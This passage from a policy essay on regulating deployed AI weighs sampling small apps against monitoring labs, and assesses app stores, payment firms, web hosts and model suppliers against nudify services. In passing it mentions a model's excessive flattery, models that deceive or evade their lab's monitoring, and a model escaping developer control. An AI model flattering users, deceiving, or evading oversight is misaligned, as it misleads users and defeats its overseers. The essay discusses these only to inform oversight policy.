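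q × h × min(L, F)

With h at 100 and F at three months, a genuine warning that comes one month ahead prevents 100 events if the developer acts on it. One that comes three months ahead prevents 300. An earlier warning prevents no more, even if it comes six years ahead, because the developer needs only three months. If every warning were genuine and prevented 300 events, one every two years would roughly justify the sample. If only a third were genuine and led to action, the sample would have to produce a warning about every eight months.

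Large companies followed niche products into the four withheld capabilities after a gap of four months to more than ten years. A regulator that tests once a year could take almost a year to notice a fault, and a four-month lead would run out before the next test in about two cases out of three. Quarterly tests would leave at least one month of that lead, provided they catch the fault the first time. For some faults, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery, there is no lead at all.

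Sampling where new problems first arrive can give earlier warning. *Simulation Study of Surveillance Strategies for Faster Detection of Novel SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Patel, Cumming and colleagues, 2023) estimated that testing 10 to 50 percent of arrivals at England's border could detect a new variant 3.5 to 6 weeks sooner than existing community surveillance. For AI, the equivalent might be to draw more of the sample from newly launched apps and apps that have just switched to a new model.

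### A sentinel system in medicine

Doctors have long used small samples to make decisions for a whole country. The usual test for gonorrhoea does not show which antibiotics will work, so American doctors follow national guidelines to choose a drug. Those guidelines rely on the Gonococcal Isolate Surveillance Project, which tests samples of the bacterium for resistance. *Assessing thresholds of resistance prevalence* reports that the United States recorded 677,769 cases in 2020, and that about 0.2 percent of the project's samples between 2016 and 2020 were resistant to ceftriaxone, the recommended drug.

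*Adaptive guidelines for the treatment of gonorrhea* explains that the World Health Organization recommends switching to another antibiotic once estimated resistance exceeds 5 percent. The WHO's surveillance programme aims to test at least 100 samples per country each year, according to *WHO global gonococcal antimicrobial surveillance programmes, 2019–22*. If 5 percent of infections are resistant, 100 random samples have a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one. At 0.2 percent, the chance is only 18 percent. Testing 100 samples will almost certainly detect resistance that is common enough to require a new drug, but it will probably miss the first few cases.

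The American project also tries to detect resistance before it becomes a problem. *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* describes alert levels deliberately set stricter than the usual laboratory limits. The share of samples that reached the alert level for the drug cefixime rose from 0.1 percent in 2006 to 1.4 percent in 2011, still well below 5 percent.

An AI regulator could copy the practice of deciding in advance what result will lead to action. For example, it could commit to testing every large assistant within a month if three of its 30 sampled apps failed in the same way. Without such a commitment, officials may see a warning and do nothing, like the attorneys general who watched Clearview's demonstration. But the comparison with medicine is limited, because resistant bacteria can spread between patients, whereas a fault in a small app may come from its founders'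 instructions and never appear anywhere else.

### Companies that learn what to expect

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial of how best to enforce the ban. Government inspectors visited some groups of market stalls on a regular schedule and others at unpredictable times. The researchers also sent mystery shoppers to try to buy the fish.

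Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls with hake for sale by 19 percentage points, compared with markets without inspections. Predictable ones reduced it by 6 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. Stallholders also learned to avoid fines. Some hid the fish in a cooler, and others put it on ice and said they had bought it before the ban.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also conclude that frequent inspections were less effective, because stallholders learned the loopholes sooner. Frequent visits reduced sales by 7 points and infrequent ones by 16. However, a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), so this is much weaker evidence than the result on predictability (p = 0.036).

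An AI company could adapt in similar ways. It could send accounts it recognises as a regulator's to a safer model, or write special replies to questions from a published test. Regulators can make this harder by using accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, changing the questions and testing without notice.

American workplaces, by contrast, showed no sign of adapting. Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces just above OSHA's cut-off for inspection with those just below it. Those above were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected, but the ones that were never inspected had no fewer injuries afterwards. Workplaces also did not seem to under-report injuries to stay below the cut-off. Doing so would have been difficult, because the cut-off usually changed each year and OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the inspection list.

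The two studies are compatible because the stallholders could learn the inspectors' schedule, while the workplaces could not easily predict OSHA's list. The American result is also a reason not to expect too much deterrence from random checks. An AI start-up that faces a small chance of a test it knows little about may well carry on as before. The stronger reason for random checks is that the regulator learns from them.

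### Watching laboratories or watching deployment

So far the comparison has covered only products that people already use. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for the most advanced AI should focus on the large companies that develop it, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American companies produce such systems, and argue that a government with little technical expertise should concentrate it. Some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, can arise during training, and users can do little to detect them later. Others, such as the theft of a research secret, need not involve a deployed product.

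The main reason to monitor laboratories is that an accident there could be so severe. Suppose one would be as bad as 10 million of the serious events in the illustrative month. If the monthly chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm equals 100 events, the same as the companion app's. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it equals 1,000 events, twice the assistant's. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so the formula can't determine whether laboratories should come first.

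But some of this harm would be irreversible. A regulator that neglects a companion app for a month can correct the mistake the following month, but it can't undo an accident that kills millions of people or a model's permanent escape from its developer's control. The laboratories therefore deserve more attention than a best guess at the probability of such harm would justify on its own.

Extra checks may also achieve more inside laboratories because so few outsiders are looking there. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the systems hardest to control are used where ordinary oversight has the least access. Companies often improve a public product when its problems become visible, but they face no such pressure over a model only their staff use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that neither policymakers nor the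 public can properly measure these risks without more information from the companies.

The argument for monitoring deployment is that many failures arise only when people use a product. Sidhu and colleagues point out that pre-release tests look for failures somebody anticipated, and that real use produces others. Signs of failure may also be scattered among developers, cloud companies and app makers, so no single organisation sees them all. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act for relying largely on companies' pre-market reports, and recommends continuing to monitor how agents behave in practice.

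*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes three kinds of information that such monitoring needs: how other companies build a model into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. With MorningCall, the developer knows something about how the model was built into the product, the founders know how people use it, and a customer's doctor may be the only person who knows about the harm. Even a year-long inspection of the laboratory might not uncover the doubled dose.

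Ball and Ramakrishnan accept part of this argument, writing that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se" and that safety often depends on the systems around a model. They still favour focusing on the developers, because they expect them to build and control most of the widely used systems. That is a good reason to watch ChatGPT, a mass-market product made by a laboratory, but it doesn't apply to MorningCall. They also limit their proposal to the new risks of the most advanced AI and leave room for other rules on particular uses.

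The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The main question is whether a given harm comes from how powerful a model is or from who is using it and for what. Hacking by an unreleased model comes from the model's power, so a laboratory is the right place to look for it. Even a weak model can give bad advice to a lonely 84-year-old, and that harm comes from the user's situation and what the model is used for.

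It makes sense to send the best experts to the laboratories, because very few people can judge whether a laboratory's monitoring of its own agents would catch a model that was trying to avoid it. Small apps are still worth testing, and far more people could do it. Every quarter, they could test 30 companion apps by talking to them, as the consumer group PIRG did with toys, and notice which ones never suggest calling a doctor.

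## Companies that can see many small deployers

A regulator that tests 30 small apps every quarter will leave thousands untested. But most small deployers depend on the same few companies to reach customers, take payments, stay online and run their models. When one of these companies changes a rule, the change applies to every deployer that uses it.

Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from "nudify" services, which, like DeepNude, make fake nudes. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos, Indicator) examined 85 such websites in 2025. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. According to WIRED's report on the study, the sites had a combined 18.5 million visitors a month and may have earned up to $36 million a year.

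In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 sites with about 40 million visitors a month. Sites averaged about 220,000 monthly visitors in both studies, so the total is higher because the 2026 list includes more sites.

| Intermediary | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The app, its age rating and its sales | Listings, adverts and in-app payments | Websites, and features its reviewers don't try |
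| Payment firm | The seller and the amounts paid | Card payments | What the product does, and payments in cryptocurrency |
| Web host or delivery service | Traffic, public pages and the customer's account | Access to the website | Sites that move to another host |
| Model host | Uploaded models, their descriptions and download counts | New downloads | Copies people already have |
| Model supplier | Requests and replies | A single reply or a whole account | The user's circumstances, and use of other models |

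Most of these companies would find MorningCall hard to check. It works over the phone, so no app store reviews it. Its payment firm sees monthly subscriptions that look like any others. The model supplier can read the calls but doesn't know the customer's medical history.

### App stores

Apple and Google both ban apps that undress people in pictures, and both review apps before listing them. For its January 2026 report *Broken Promises*, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and tested the apps it found on AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. It found 64 apps that could undress a woman or put her in minimal clothing, with 55 in Google's store, 47 in Apple's, and 38 of them in both.

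These apps had 705 million downloads and earned $117 million. Many were general tools for swapping faces or making videos, so most of the downloads may have been unrelated to nudity. After the researchers shared their list, Google removed 31 of the apps and Apple removed 27.

Similar apps were still available after the removals. In April, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* tested the top ten results for each of seven search terms and found that about 40 percent of the apps in each store could digitally undress women. Apple and Google were running adverts for some of them, and the stores' autocomplete suggested searches that led to more. Apple then removed 15 more apps and Google removed seven more.

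The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found many nudifier apps in March, but none when it repeated its searches in June. The stores had evidently dealt with apps advertised as nudifiers. But a face-swap app with an innocent description can do the same thing, and a search for "undress" may not find it.

App stores are therefore a good place to intervene, but they acted only after repeated outside tests. British law gives the regulator little power to make them act. The Online Safety Act requires social networks and search engines, but not app stores, to assess the risk of illegal content.

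### Payment firms

Civitai, an American site where people share image-generating models, changed its rules when it was about to lose card payments. Many of its users had adapted models to imitate real people, and 404 Media had repeatedly reported that others used these models to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes the first changes, which banned some sexual content and stopped people from earning money from images of real people.

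That did not satisfy the card processor. Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would end that Friday, but the processor left a day early. The same day, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing all models and images of real people. Civitai said this was a condition for continuing talks with other payment firms, though it also cited new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

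Civitai kept operating and promised payment by cryptocurrency and bank transfer within a week. In October, it announced that a separate site without sexual content would take cards, while its main site would continue to allow sexual images.

Users also saved many of the banned models. They had begun organising to copy them earlier in May, when Civitai first mentioned pressure from payment firms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, a much larger model host. Researchers had previously counted nearly 35,000 models of real people across several sites, so the ban may have made many of them harder to find, at least for a while.

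Payment pressure worked on Civitai because the company had investors and a lawful business to protect. Nudify sites have less to lose, and many have found ways around the card companies. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites closely, it found card payments that went through cryptocurrency intermediaries while customers saw a familiar checkout page. One site accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and also recruited people to collect money through their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

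At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging service can buy through Apple's or Google's app store. Apple or Google takes the payment but may not know that the customer will spend the Stars on a fake nude.

### Web hosts

Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 nudify sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list, and Vercel, another web company, served 28. Together, the two companies could disrupt almost three-quarters of the sites. The institute found no sign that either company knew what these customers were doing.

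Hosts may also know more than the public about who runs a site. The owner's name was hidden in the public registration records of 80 percent of the sites, but the researchers found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator, for instance because they used the same icon. A host could check whether the same person pays for all the sites in a group.

A site that loses its host can move, and the institute points out that the software behind most of these sites makes this quick. It can also be hard to tell which country's authorities should act. One of the busiest sites had companies in both England and Belize, and its terms of service were governed by Estonian law.

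The best-known case is MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual videos, mostly of celebrities. It closed in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images without consent.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measures what happened on three other websites. For each section that hosted fakes, it combines data from the same website's other pornographic sections to forecast how many posts the section would have had without the closure and the new law. It then compares the forecast with the actual number over the next 23 weeks.

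| Section | Average weekly posts above or below forecast | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Yes |
| Website A, AI and fakes | +737 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | No |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | No |

The researchers judged whether a change was clear by making the same calculation for sections that did not specialise in fakes. In the first three rows, the change stood out more than in any of those sections. On 4chan, the number of posts rose above the forecast soon after the House vote and kept rising through May. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86 percent asked someone to make a fake.

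Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law mostly moved activity elsewhere. Their figures are better evidence that total activity didn't fall than that the closure caused the rise. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its former users could hardly account for 737 extra posts a week on Website A alone. Website A's increase also began in March, before the closure. Image tools were improving throughout the period, which would have increased posts of AI fakes but not of ordinary pornography. The forecast can't separate the effect of better tools from the effect of the closure.

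Nudify sites were also resilient. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the top sites had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. Visits to one, Clothoff, had more than doubled. Five of the ten still used Cloudflare and six offered Google login, so most of the companies that could have cut the sites off had not yet tried.

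### Model hosts

Companies such as Hugging Face and Civitai can examine a model when someone uploads it. Civitai evidently recognised some of the risky requests on its site. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the site put a notice on some paid requests for a real person's likeness, reminding users that it allowed only non-sexual images.

Removing a model after publication achieves much less than refusing to publish it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected links to 1,451 sexual models from 4chan threads and the guides they referred to. Nearly all the links led to one archive. Hugging Face or Civitai had originally hosted almost all the models there, and 63 percent had disappeared from their original host at least once, yet people could still download them.

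A ban on models of particular people also mainly protects female celebrities. The models that imitate one person were overwhelmingly of them, because making one takes a collection of photos. But about 56 percent of the 24,105 fake images and videos that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan over 41 days showed people who were not celebrities. Newer tools can make a fake from a single photo, so someone can make a fake of a classmate without a model of that person.

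Most of this production used open-weight models. The video model Wan produced two-thirds of the videos, and versions of Stable Diffusion produced 42 percent of the fully synthetic images. Someone who runs such a model on a home computer needs no app store, payment firm or web host, so the only company that could have intervened is the one that hosted the download, perhaps years earlier.

### Model suppliers

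A company that rents out access to its model can see what customers ask for and can cut them off, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. Laboratories often use this power. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) records 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition records 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July edition records 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

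A 16-fold rise in a year does not mean misuse rose 16-fold, because Anthropic gained customers and may have become better at detecting violations. A single reseller can also open thousands of accounts, and the 2026 figures may include bans for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The totals do not separate companies that build products from people who chat with Claude, so they can't show how many small deployers lost access.

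The laboratories' case studies are more informative, but they mostly concern deliberate wrongdoing. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking. About two-thirds of the account holders had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations such as fraud, surveillance and political influence. The founders of MorningCall are careless rather than malicious, so a team that looks for criminals would be unlikely to notice them.

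One supplier also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. It also describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Intermediaries can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a tip from WhatsApp.

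A supplier may also protect its own product better than the products its customers build. In April 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found that xAI's Grok app refused to undress women in photos, but a small Grok-based image app called Uncensored AI produced a topless picture on request. Its developer in Tokyo said he had "no idea" Grok could do this and tightened the app's settings. xAI could have prevented the problem in every app built on Grok by applying its own app's restrictions to the model it sells access to.

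### Objections to relying on intermediaries

Payment firms and hosts can stop lawful activity without a hearing. Civitai's ban covered every image of a real person, including innocent ones. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that the payment company Stripe refused to serve the adult industry while processing payments for Civitai. 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes* reports that Stripe later cut off WishTender, a gift-list service that is popular with sex workers but does not allow nudity.

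This objection is a good reason for legislators to decide what is unlawful and for intermediaries to give their customers reasons and a way to appeal. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, passed in April 2026, makes it a crime to supply nudify tools, so a host that removes one is not inventing a rule. The objection is stronger for companion apps, which are lawful and help some people, and a payment firm should not decide how affectionate those chatbots may be.

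Monitoring by model suppliers also exposes ordinary customers' private conversations. Suppose a supplier scans a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. If the scan catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, staff who read every flagged conversation would read about 10,000 harmless ones to find 90 dangerous ones. A second automated check could reduce the number they read, and a regulator can ask for totals instead of transcripts. App stores can avoid the problem because they can test an app without reading anything its users write.

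Intermediaries also earn money from the customers they are supposed to police. Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases, so their share of the $117 million was at most about $35 million over the apps' lifetimes. That is very little for companies of their size, so neglect is a more likely explanation than greed. In May 2026, a coalition of 55 civil society groups, including the privacy group EPIC, asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies (EPIC, 2026). The threat of a penalty could make neglect more expensive than checking the apps.

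### What a regulator could do directly

A regulator can buy a product and test it as an ordinary customer would, as the Singaporean researchers did with companion chatbots. The Tech Transparency Project used only free features, so it could not fully test apps that required payment. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue did not generate any images, because it did not want to pay the operators or help train their models. A regulator with a budget and clear legal authority could pay for the features these groups did not test and keep the results as evidence.

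Testing would have to cover each version of an app. WonderSnap, a video app, refused to make a woman topless on an iPhone but did so on an Android phone. The tests would also have to be repeated. By April, two of the apps from the January tests no longer produced nudes, though they would still put a woman in a bikini.

Such tests can be cheap. In the earlier example, a small app took priority over the large assistant if checking it cost less than $200. WonderSnap charged $9.99 a week, and a test like this takes little time. Fixes can also be quick. The Polish developer of one dress-up app released stricter filters for Android within days of the January tests. Many other developers never replied, and the regulator could ask the app store to remove their apps.

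Tests will still miss harms that develop over months, so deployers should also have to report serious incidents. A two-person firm can't produce the kind of report Anthropic publishes, but it can say what happened, which model and instructions were in use, whether anyone was hurt, and what the firm has changed. The duty should cover near misses and apply regardless of the firm's size.

Firms will report more if they aren't automatically fined for what they disclose. American aviation already works this way for pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA.

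The founders of MorningCall would have had nothing to report, because they did not read the transcripts. The regulator should therefore accept reports from anyone and require each product to tell its users where to send them. MorningCall could give the address in its welcome letter, where a customer's daughter or pharmacist might find it. If several reports were about the same model, the regulator could ask that model's supplier to warn every other deployer using it.
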